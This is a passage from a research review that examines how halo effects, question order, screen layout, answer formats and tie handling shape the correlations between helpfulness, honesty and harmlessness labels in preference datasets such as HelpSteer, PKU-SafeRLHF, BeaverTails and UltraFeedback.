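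In HelpSteer2, each extra point of verbosity went with 0.10 more points of helpfulness, down from 0.27 in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues conclude that wordiness influenced the annotators less. That may be true, but HelpSteer2's responses were also three times as long on average, and an extra sentence probably adds more to an answer of 500 characters than to one of 1,500.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to have the new raters score some of the old responses. Without that, the change shows only that the correlation between two criteria can differ substantially between datasets, even when the criteria have the same names.

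### Labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

The HelpSteer datasets have no harmlessness scores. The largest public dataset with both helpfulness and harmlessness labels is probably *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built at Peking University as a sibling of BeaverTails. It has 166,800 preference labels on pairs of responses, and nearly all its prompts are designed to provoke harm. A team of 28 annotators chose the more helpful response in each pair, the more harmless one, and the better one overall. GPT-4 first suggested safety labels and supplied an analysis. Each annotator then made their own judgements on all the questions after reading the same analysis.

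The instructions may also have encouraged annotators to find conflicts. They describe safety as a dimension that "often conflicts with the other three dimensions" (accuracy, information and instruction-following, which together make up helpfulness), and give the example of bomb-making instructions that become less safe as they become more accurate and complete. An annotator who has just read this could easily expect the more helpful response to be the more harmful one. That may be true of most such requests, but the labels are poor evidence for it because the annotation instructions suggested it in advance.

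The labels do not always conflict. In one published example, a user wants to bribe an official, and the annotators found advice to see a lawyer both more helpful and more harmless than instructions for the bribe. In another, both responses explain how to break into a government database, and the annotators preferred one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* does not report how often the two labels disagree. Vu and colleagues found conflicts in 50–60% of the pairs they used from it, but they identified conflicts using reward-model scores, and their method tends to select conflicting pairs. The best available figure based on labels is 53.83%, which Li and colleagues counted in BeaverTails.

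This is less dramatic than it sounds. Two completely unrelated criteria would disagree on half of all pairs. If each label counts as +1 when it favours one response and −1 when it favours the other, and the responses appear in random order, the correlation between the labels is

correlation = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in conflict)

For BeaverTails this gives −0.08, so the two labels are almost unrelated on prompts written to provoke harm, under a definition that lets a harmful answer count as helpful. As the previous section explained, halo could be hiding a stronger conflict, so the small figure doesn't by itself show that the conflict is weak. Reward models disagree much more sharply. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), they rank only about 26% of response pairs the same way.

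*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a small GPT-4 model to check 43,452 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. In 82.2% of them, the response that annotators had marked as safer was itself unsafe, and only 16.0% paired a safe response with an unsafe one. Most of these harmlessness labels therefore pick the less harmful of two harmful answers, whereas developers usually need to decide whether a model should help or refuse.

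### Honesty labels from an AI judge

UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, is unusual in having a separate label for honesty. A single AI judge, GPT-4, scored responses to 63,967 prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) reports how often the better response on each criterion differs from the better one on helpfulness, in both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The table adds the BeaverTails figure and converts each rate into a correlation with the formula above.

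| Dataset | Criterion compared with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Correlation of the two pair labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (people) | Correctness | 2.7% | +0.95 |
| | Coherence | 6.7% | +0.87 |
| | Complexity | 20.2% | +0.60 |
| | Verbosity | 22.6% | +0.55 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Instruction-following | 16.4% | +0.67 |
| | Honesty | 18.1% | +0.64 |
| | Truthfulness | 19.2% | +0.62 |
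| BeaverTails (people) | Harmlessness | 53.8% | −0.08 |

The HelpSteer correlations are higher in this table than among the original scores, especially for complexity. One reason is that Tsoi and Dönmez left out every pair of responses that tied on either criterion, which removes many close calls. Another is that they compared only responses to the same prompt. The figures in this table are therefore comparable with each other but not with the 0.85 and 0.94 above.

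GPT-4's honesty and truthfulness labels diverge from helpfulness labels far more often than the contractors' correctness labels do. This difference doesn't establish that GPT-4 is better at separating criteria, because honesty may be a more distinct quality than HelpSteer's version of correctness, and the prompts and responses also differed. Among pairs with a clear winner on both helpfulness and honesty, GPT-4 usually rated the more helpful response as more honest, but it did the opposite in nearly a fifth.

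### How unusual are these figures?

In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) gathered human scores of generated text on several criteria for six tasks, including summaries, image captions and dialogue. They compared the criteria using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two criteria put responses in the same order. Most pairs of criteria had correlations below 0.5, and many were below 0.3. For image captions, the correlation between correctness and thoroughness was 0.41.

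Kendall's tau is usually smaller than the ordinary correlation for the same data. If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.71, and 0.3 to about 0.45. By that standard, the correlation of 0.50 between coherence and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is unremarkable. Sai and colleagues found their highest tau, 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a conversation was, which are nearly the same thing. That tau converts to an ordinary correlation of about 0.93. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 are about as hard to tell apart, which is another reason to suspect that the two questions overlap.

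These older results also suggest that people don't inevitably give similar scores on every criterion. Crowdworkers provided many of the ratings, and their scores for different criteria were often only weakly related. In machine translation, however, an earlier study found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy, and the organisers of the field's main competition now ask for one overall score.

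### Which pairs of objectives have human labels?

NVIDIA has since moved in the same direction. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filtered out unsafe prompts and collected only an overall preference between responses from more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. We can't calculate a correlation between criteria from a single label, though this approach may be a sensible way to train a reward model.

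One human-labelled dataset, MultiPref, covers something close to all three objectives. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as having 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. Each rater recorded an overall preference and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Because each pair has four raters, researchers can compare one person's helpfulness label with another's harmlessness label.

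The Open Assistant dataset, labelled by volunteers, has five-point ratings of quality, its closest measure of helpfulness, and labels for toxicity. Wang and colleagues report that quality correlated +0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour, but give no figure for toxicity. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels on separate conversations, so their data can't be used to measure how the two correlate.

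| Pair of objectives | Human labels on the same responses | AI labels on the same responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF (with advice from GPT-4), MultiPref; Open Assistant for toxicity only | None in these datasets |
| Helpfulness and honesty | Accuracy only: HelpSteer, HelpSteer2, MultiPref | UltraFeedback |
| Honesty and harmlessness | Accuracy only: MultiPref | None in these datasets |

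The human labels in the honesty rows measure whether a response is accurate. They leave out much of what Askell and colleagues meant by honesty, such as expressing the right degree of confidence and not misrepresenting the assistant's own abilities. An assistant can be right by luck, or wrong despite being honest. None of these datasets has human labels for this broader kind of honesty alongside human labels for helpfulness or harmlessness.

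## Do experiments find halo in ratings of generated text?

An experiment can help separate halo from true covariation, either by keeping the text fixed and changing how people rate it, or by changing one feature of the text and checking whether ratings of other features change too. Researchers have run only a few such experiments on generated text. Most deal with fluency and accuracy, so they are more relevant to honesty labels than to harmlessness labels.

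### Rating the criteria together or apart

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (*RankME*, 2018) tested whether people separate criteria better when they rate each one in a separate task. Three crowdworkers rated each output from three systems that turn a structured list of facts into a short text, with 100 outputs per system. The criteria were naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced the text), informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the list) and quality (an overall judgement of grammar, fluency, adequacy and anything else that mattered).

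In one version, workers rated texts on all three criteria in a single task, while in the other, each criterion had a separate task. The researchers ran both versions with three kinds of scale: an ordinary six-point scale, magnitude estimation, and the paper's own RankME method. In magnitude estimation, a worker who finds a text twice as good as a reference text gives it twice the reference's number. RankME also has workers rank the competing outputs.

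| Criteria | Scale | Correlation when rated together | Correlation when rated in separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| | Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| | Magnitude estimation | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Six-point | 0.15 | −0.18 |
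| | Magnitude estimation | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| | RankME | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The first three rows look like a clear case of halo. Ratings of naturalness and quality are correlated when people give both in one task, but the correlation disappears on every scale when they give them in separate tasks.

The separate tasks also hid the list of facts from workers who rated only naturalness, because the researchers considered it irrelevant to that question. Workers who can see that a text leaves out half the facts may mark it down for naturalness as well as quality, but without the list they can't tell that anything is missing. Hiding the list might therefore have lowered the correlation even if the same person had still answered both questions. To separate the two explanations, the experiment needed a version with separate tasks and the list always visible.

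The joint task on its own gives better evidence, because the missing list doesn't affect it. Novikova and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. On the six-point scale it was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality, so the workers had almost nothing in common in how they scored either one. This puts a ceiling on how much of the correlation can come from anything they all saw in the texts:

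highest shared correlation = √(0.07 × 0.02) ≈ 0.04

Averaging the three workers' scores first cancels some of the error, but the ceiling is still only about 0.10, so most of the observed 0.54 must come from the individual workers. Leniency may explain some of that, and halo is the other obvious candidate.

### Why one correlation rose

With separate tasks, the correlation between informativeness and quality rose on all three scales, and on the six-point scale it went from no correlation to 0.54. If separate tasks only removed halo, this correlation should have fallen too.

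Random error probably explains much of this. When workers rated quality alongside the other criteria, they agreed so little that a real link with informativeness could hardly show up. The same calculation puts the highest correlation to expect at 0.14. In the separate task, agreement on quality rose to 0.41 and this ceiling rose to 0.57, close to the correlation the researchers found. Asking one question at a time seems to have reduced both halo and noise. Reducing both can raise or lower a correlation, so a rise after a project splits its questions doesn't necessarily mean the labels got worse.

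The change for naturalness and informativeness is the most relevant to trade-offs, but it is at most a hint that joint rating hid one. A real conflict is plausible, since a sentence crammed with facts often sounds unnatural. On the six-point scale, the two criteria had a slight positive correlation when workers rated them in one task and a slight negative correlation when they rated them separately, and both were statistically significant. However, the other two scales gave correlations too close to zero to count as evidence of a conflict, and raters agreed much more on naturalness with one of them, RankME, than with the six-point scale (0.42, compared with 0.12).

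Novikova and colleagues have published their ratings and the code for their tasks, so other researchers could run the missing version. It would be worth running with newer systems, because the 2018 outputs were short texts built from supplied facts, and none were responses to requests for medical advice.

### An answer to the wrong question

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied text much closer to a chatbot's. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

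The researchers also slipped in some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but the mismatch doesn't make its facts less true or add contradictions within it. The instructions explicitly told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, and to accept correct but irrelevant information as factually accurate.

Workers nevertheless marked the misplaced answers as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, but not as more repetitive, worse formatted or more likely to refuse the request.

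Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression that an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it. That may be right, but a general impression should lower every score, and here it lowered only some of them. The two criteria that wrongly moved are also the two that people could most easily confuse with "does not match the request". Someone who reads a summary of the wrong article may well call it inaccurate, or say that it contradicts the article, whatever the instructions say. This looks more like a failure to tell the criteria apart, which is another of the accounts of halo that Fisicaro and Lance set out. (Repetition and refusals are also easy to check, so an impression may have less room to influence them.)

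The consequence is the same for anyone using the labels. Irrelevant answers are unhelpful, so if raters also mark them as inaccurate, accuracy and helpfulness will appear more closely related than they are.

### Confident errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers from five language models. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively and persuasively, cautiously and uncertainly, in complex language, or in simple language, and compared the results with answers written without such instructions. Separate groups of workers gave the 1,500 answers overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

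The tone could also have changed how many errors the answers really contained, so the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Respond cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
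| Respond authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers put the three groups in the opposite order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most.

It is less certain that authoritative answers really were less accurate. The researchers' percentages imply that they found errors in 14 of 57 authoritative answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, and the researchers concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' failure to notice errors in authoritative answers is too large for these problems to explain. They reported errors in those answers at about a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for the cautious answers.

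Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones (4.4% and 5.1%), so not every kind of polish impressed them.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores (0.68). The correlation alone doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good. However, the answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest overall scores, which suggests that tone itself has some influence.

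Together, these two effects can make objectives appear to agree when they don't. If confident answers look both better and more accurate, labels for overall quality and accuracy will rise together, even among answers where the two are unrelated. The labels could rise together even if confidence made the answers less accurate, and halo from confidence would then hide a conflict between the objectives.

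### Why honesty labels are especially exposed

A rater can often tell whether an answer is useful by reading it, but its honesty depends on things that are not on the page, such as whether its claims are true and whether the model has good grounds for its confidence. Checking takes time. Hosking and colleagues asked workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them 60 pence to check two answers for all the error types, so many may not have bothered. A rater who doesn't check can still notice how confident the answer sounds.

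Tone is a particularly bad substitute here because it is part of what an honesty label should measure. Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty includes expressing the right degree of confidence. Raters may score an assistant that admits it is unsure as less accurate and less helpful, even though it may be doing what developers want. They may also give high scores on both to an assistant that bluffs. Labels collected this way could make honesty and helpfulness appear to go together when, for some questions, users actually prefer false confidence to an honest "I don't know".

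The experiments provide almost no direct evidence about harmlessness. Fewer than 1% of the answers in the first experiment contained anything that workers considered harmful, and the researchers dropped the question about harm from the second.

Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score, and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, well ahead of factual mistakes. If a refusal makes raters dislike the whole answer, that dislike could affect their other labels too. As an earlier section explained, two unrelated objectives can look opposed when raters' overall impression gets worse as caution increases.

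### Does checking for errors change the overall score?

The workers who marked errors in these experiments then gave an overall score. Their scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than did the scores from people who had never seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence of priming, meaning that the list changed what people paid attention to when they judged the whole answer.

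Priming is plausible, but the comparison also changes whether the same person marked the errors and gave the overall score. When one worker does both, that worker's factual mistakes, for example, affect both judgements, so the two should correlate more strongly even without priming. A fairer test would compare one worker's error marks with the overall score from another worker who had also seen the list.

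Average scores hardly changed. In the first experiment, the average for each of the five sources of text changed by at most 0.13 points on the five-point scale. A project that added a checklist could therefore see stable averages and miss a substantial change in how its criteria correlate. Experiments with offensive-language labels test the order and layout of questions more directly.

### Better agreement does not mean less halo

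Developers more often judge a labelling scheme by how well its raters agree. *Safe RLHF* defends separate questions on this basis. The agreement rates, given in the first section, were 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference.

One overall question would produce more disagreement because raters care about the two objectives to different degrees. Suppose answer A gives clear instructions for something dangerous and answer B politely declines. Two raters may agree that A follows the request better and that B is safer, but disagree about which is better overall. Separate questions have the advantage that raters don't have to make that choice. This advantage is unrelated to whether a rater's judgement of how well an answer follows the request influences their judgement of its safety.

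Raters can agree closely and still show halo, because agreement compares different people's answers to the same question, while halo concerns one person's answers to different questions. If every rater picked the better-written response each time, they would agree perfectly on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two labels would always match, even though nobody had judged either quality.

The procedure in *Safe RLHF* could easily have let one judgement affect another. Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe. Annotators then ranked two responses to the same prompt for both harmlessness and helpfulness, so the same people judged both criteria, though in separate questions. The researchers had also learned from early discussions that workers could find the "artificially decoupled" criteria hard to understand, and they wrote guides to help.

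They adapted these guides from BeaverTails, where Ji and colleagues showed annotators the existing safety labels and told them to use those labels in their rankings. Since safe responses had to rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness, the labels would have raised agreement without annotators making any further judgement. Seeing "unsafe" next to a response might also lower its helpfulness ranking, although the instructions told annotators to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness because "what is important is to get the job done!"

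Another instruction in the BeaverTails guide pushed the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings closer together. It told annotators to rank a safe answer with more advice, facts and guidance as safer than a bare refusal, and such an answer will often look more helpful too. The guide therefore encouraged the two rankings to conflict for some pairs and agree for others. It also told annotators not to consider honesty, except in special cases such as those involving law or personal safety.

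The raters in *Safe RLHF* were not typical crowdworkers either. The project started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. The researchers then checked a sample from every batch and required 90% agreement with their judgements. This is sensible quality control, but it selects people who think like the researchers, so it won't remove any bias the researchers have.

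Separating the questions doesn't always lead to good agreement either. In BeaverTails, which also used separate rankings, annotators agreed only 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. That is about the same as for the single question in *Safe RLHF*, though the comparison is loose because the two projects labelled different responses. Clearer definitions may matter as much as separate questions. Ji and colleagues at first had workers judge safety and rank the responses in one step. When they had workers consider specific categories of harm first, agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%.

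PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji et al.) also reports high agreement, but its annotators could see GPT-4's advice. Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the human quality-control team 85.1% of the time. A batch went back for relabelling if GPT-4 rejected more than a fifth of the labels it checked. This agreement therefore partly measures how closely people followed the same advice. If GPT-4 overrated confident answers, for example, many annotators might repeat its mistake and so appear more reliable.

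### Recent experiments

Newer studies have looked at impressions that come from outside the text. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. To measure performance, an AI judge scored what participants produced with the models. Its scores correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.58 for image generation, but only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for making up acronyms. If the judge measured performance this badly on two of the three tasks, users' ratings would look unrelated to performance even if users judged it accurately. Expectations may still matter a great deal, but the study probably understates the effect of performance.

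*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a related bias, in which beliefs about who wrote a text affect how both human and AI evaluators judge its literary style. Labelling projects can avoid most of this bias by not telling raters where an answer came from. AI judges may also show halo, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures this by comparing them with trained human raters of essays.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment on current chatbot answers that used separate raters for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In a simple design, one group would rate all three criteria, three other groups would rate one each, and everyone would see the full prompt. If helpfulness and harmlessness correlated much more strongly in the first group, and agreement on each criterion stayed about the same, individual raters would be the likely cause. To detect a bias that all the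 groups share, researchers would also have to vary the answers, as Hosking and colleagues did.

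## How do question order, screen layout and answer format change the labels?

Raters may apply a label more or less often depending on whether two questions share a screen, which one comes first, and what answers are allowed. Some answer formats also determine whether two labels correlate positively or negatively, regardless of the responses being rated.

### One screen or two

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 American crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Each worker used one of five layouts, assigned at random, and each tweet was labelled by three workers in each layout. All workers read the same definitions, which allowed a tweet to be hateful, offensive, both or neither.

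| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

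Workers applied both labels least often when the labels were on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this is the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. The layout also makes it easy to tick one box and move on.

When workers went through all their tweets for one label and then again for the other, they applied the second label less often than workers who had started with it. Kern and colleagues suggest that workers may have been less careful in the second round because they were tired. Order mattered much less when workers answered both questions about a tweet before moving to the next. Hate speech labels fell from 29.6% to 28.2% when that question came second, which the paper reports as statistically significant. But 1.4 points is only about twice the standard error even if every label is treated as independent, and 50 labels from one person are not independent.

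The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate version of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested every version on labels from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and those without it) ranged from 77.2% for the version trained on one-screen labels to 80.2% for a version trained on labels from one of the two-screen layouts. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

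These gaps are small, but the models trained on one-screen labels also disagreed with the others about which tweets were offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models from the other four layouts agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, and with the one-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. (Layout may matter for AI annotators too, as a later section discusses.)

### A rate is not a correlation

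These results show how often workers applied each label, but a trade-off depends on how often they applied both to the same tweet. The one-screen percentages are compatible with a correlation anywhere from −0.62, if workers never applied both, to +0.59, if they marked every hateful tweet as offensive too.

The public dataset, *tweet annotation experiments*, lists both labels from every worker for every tweet, so anyone can calculate the real figure for each layout. The first worker in the table, who used the one-screen layout, marked 16 of 50 tweets as hate speech and 21 as offensive, but only three as both. The correlation between the two labels is −0.32, which is odd because most hate speech is presumably offensive. The worker seems to have treated the two boxes as alternatives, although the layout allowed both.

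We can't tell from one worker what the other 183 who used that layout did. But if many of them did the same, putting both labels on one screen would have created an apparent conflict between the labels and would also explain why both were so rare. The same could happen in a project that puts boxes for "unhelpful" and "harmful" side by side.

### Carry-over and contrast

A judgement can pull the next one toward it (carry-over, which psychologists call assimilation) or push it away (contrast). Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example of each in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*: an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical, while a very tall person can make others seem short.

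A small addition to the earlier model of a rating shows what this does to a correlation. Suppose the rater scores the first criterion correctly, and then adds a fraction c of that score, measured from the average, to the score for the second. If both qualities have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of ρ, then

observed correlation = (ρ + c) / √(1 + 2cρ + c²)

If two qualities are unrelated, carry-over of c = 0.3 produces a correlation of +0.29 between their ratings, and contrast of c = −0.3 produces −0.29. If the true correlation is −0.3, carry-over of c = 0.3 reduces the measured correlation to zero.

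Reversing the question order doesn't reveal this kind of carry-over if it is equally strong in both directions, because the correlation stays the same whichever criterion comes first. Researchers have to separate the questions instead, for example by putting time or other questions between them.

*Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (Kim, 2020) tested how the order of criteria affects essay marking. Eleven newly trained raters in South Korea scored 30 English essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They saw one criterion at a time and could not go back to change a score. Each rater marked all the essays three times, in separate sessions that used the standard order, the reverse order and a random order.

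The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random order. Kim attributes the higher correlations in the two fixed orders to carry-over between similar criteria scored one after the other. Content and organisation are closely related, as are vocabulary and language use, and both fixed orders keep each pair together. The impression a rater forms while scoring content could then influence the score for organisation.

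The explanation is reasonable, but the differences are tiny for a study with 30 essays. They also depend on the averaging method, since a plain average of the published correlations is 0.73 for both the standard and the random order. Kim relies more on a statistical model in which the criteria differed more clearly in difficulty when their order was random. Differences in difficulty reflect how far apart the criteria's average scores were, but a rater can give organisation lower marks overall and still let each essay's content score influence its organisation score.

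To choose suitable essays for the study, Kim had four experienced teachers mark the same texts on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. Correlations between criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 for these teachers, compared with 0.60 to 0.90 for the new raters who used the standard order. The correlation between content and organisation was 0.61 for the teachers and 0.90 for the new raters. This comparison was not the study's main purpose, and experience may explain some of the gap, since no new raters marked one criterion per session. Still, the gap is far larger than any Kim got by shuffling the criteria, so separating the questions in time looks like the better change to try.

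The layout of a scoring guide can also affect scores. Many guides are grids, with a column for each criterion and a row for each level of quality. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that the grid in a large writing test led markers to give scores that researchers would usually read as a halo effect. Kim also describes an eye-tracking study by Winke and Lim, in which raters looked longest at the criterion on the far left of the guide and least at the one on the far right. A project that always puts harmlessness last may therefore get less careful harmlessness labels.

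### The order of the items

Raters can also judge an item by contrast with the items they saw before it. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some workers saw mild tweets before a middle group of tweets, and others saw more hateful ones first. Workers who saw the mild tweets first marked 51% of the middle tweets as hate speech, compared with 33% for the others.

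Contrast with earlier items is a serious risk for harmlessness labels, because developers often collect them in batches of prompts written to provoke harm. After reading several sets of instructions for weapons, a rater may judge a rude or slightly reckless answer harmless. If contrast affects the harmlessness labels but not the helpfulness labels, and the items come in random order, it adds random error and pulls the correlation between the two labels toward zero.

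Gradual drift in how workers label over a long batch seems to matter much less. Beck and colleagues reanalysed the labels from the five-layout experiment and found that workers applied both the hate speech and offensive-language labels less often as they went on. By the fiftieth tweet, the chance of a hate speech label had fallen by about 2.8 percentage points, and the chance of an offensive-language label by about 4.5.

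Even this drift is uncertain. Each tweet kept the same position for all 15 people who labelled it, so the slope could arise if milder tweets landed later in the batches by chance. The published standard errors treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although there were only 3,000 random placements. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of the randomisation could explain the result. If the drift is real, it would raise the correlation between the two labels by less than 0.001.

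### Formats that fix the sign

The experiment on the order of tweets, reported in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), also varied the answer format. The 1,007 workers each labeled the same 20 tweets in one of three ways. Some chose the single category that fitted best. Others answered a question about hate speech first, and saw the question about offensive language only if they said no. The rest started with offensive language, and saw the question about hate speech only if they said yes.

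The percentages below come from Kern and colleagues' summary of the experiment. The last column shows the correlation between the two labels that these percentages imply, counting a question that a worker never saw as a "no".

| Format | Hate speech | Offensive but not hateful | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among hate speech, offensive language and neither | 41.3% | 40.0% | −0.68 |
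| Hate speech first, offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | −0.69 |
| Offensive language first, hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | +0.49 |

Between the last two rows, the correlation changes from −0.69 to +0.49, although the tweets are the same and the percentages are fairly similar. Raters cannot apply both labels when the hate speech question comes first, and when it comes second they can call a tweet hateful only if they have already called it offensive. These rules determine the sign of the correlation, so each question order would produce the same sign with any set of tweets.

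For two categories that exclude each other, the formula is

correlation = −√(p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items in each category. If three categories are equally common, any two of them correlate −0.5.

The tweets in these experiments came from a 2017 dataset that used "hate speech" and "offensive language" as mutually exclusive labels, which Kern and colleagues considered too restrictive and difficult for annotators. A researcher who correlated the original labels would have found a strong negative correlation even if every annotator believed that all hate speech is offensive. Asking raters to choose the main problem with an answer from "unhelpful", "dishonest" and "harmful" would produce the same result.

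Ranking qualities against each other also guarantees a negative correlation. Suppose raters say which of an answer's three qualities is strongest, which comes next and which is weakest, and they score these as 3, 2 and 1. The three scores add up to 6 for a superb answer and for a terrible one, so their sum never varies. The variance of a sum is the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them. For k qualities, each with variance v and with an average covariance of c, this means that

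kv + k(k − 1)c = 0, so c / v = −1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation is therefore −0.5 for three qualities and −1 for two, regardless of the answers. Even if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness really correlated at +0.9, the rankings would show an average of −0.5. If the variances are unequal, the average covariance is still negative, so at least one pair of qualities must appear to conflict.

Any method that fixes the total, such as asking raters to divide 100 points among the three qualities, has this effect. Researchers can also cause it after the labels are collected by subtracting each answer's average score from its three scores, perhaps hoping to remove halo, because the new scores always add up to zero.

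### Separate comparisons and a single choice

Most preference datasets ask raters to compare responses, and this avoids the problem as long as raters compare them on each criterion separately. Response A can win on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, lose on all three, or win on some and lose on others. A win on one criterion takes nothing away from another, so the format leaves the correlation free to fall anywhere between −1 and +1. (Other rules can still restrict it, as the ranking rules in BeaverTails do.)

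Comparing two responses also keeps a rater's generosity from making the criteria correlate, because a rater who likes everything still has to pick a winner. Halo effects can still make them correlate.

A single overall choice hides how the rater weighed the criteria, though it does not force any correlation between them. Suppose response A is two points more helpful and response B is one point more harmless. A rater who gives helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w will choose A whenever 2w > 1 − w, or w is above one third. Raters with helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.9 will both choose A, and so will a rater who never noticed the harm.

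Researchers can use many pairs to estimate the weights on each criterion that best explain people's choices, but only if they have separate scores for each criterion. Without those scores, a reward model trained on overall choices learns an unmeasured mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Ties

Two responses are often equally good on some criterion, and projects handle these ties differently. When Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer2-Preference, they gave annotators six degrees of preference and no option for a tie, although annotators could reject both responses as invalid. The researchers wanted annotators to commit to a preference and look harder for differences. Even so, 22% of the pairs ended up tied because annotators disagreed enough for the average preference to round to zero. The researchers left these pairs out of the training data.

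Forcing raters to choose between tied responses can distort the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness labels if they break ties systematically. Suppose two responses are equally harmless in 40% of pairs, and the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are unrelated in the rest. If raters break the ties at random, the overall correlation stays at zero. If they label the more helpful response as more harmless, the correlation rises to +0.4. If they choose the more cautious response, and this is always the less helpful one, the correlation falls to −0.4, and the apparent trade-off comes entirely from pairs in which neither response was safer.

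Dropping close calls exaggerates whatever correlation exists between the labels. Suppose the differences between two responses on helpfulness and on harmlessness follow bell curves and correlate −0.5. If raters pick the correct winner on both criteria for every pair, the labels correlate −0.33. Dropping every pair in which the responses are less than half a standard deviation apart on either criterion leaves about 40% of the pairs, and their labels correlate −0.64. If the differences instead correlate +0.5, the label correlation rises from +0.33 to +0.64. When comparing correlations across datasets, it is therefore worth checking how each one handled ties.

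### Ratings against preferences

Rating scales allow ties, and scales with few points produce many. When two responses had the same helpfulness score in HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences capture finer differences than a five-point scale. This is probably partly true, but the preference question asked which response was better overall, so some of these preferences may have reflected qualities other than helpfulness.

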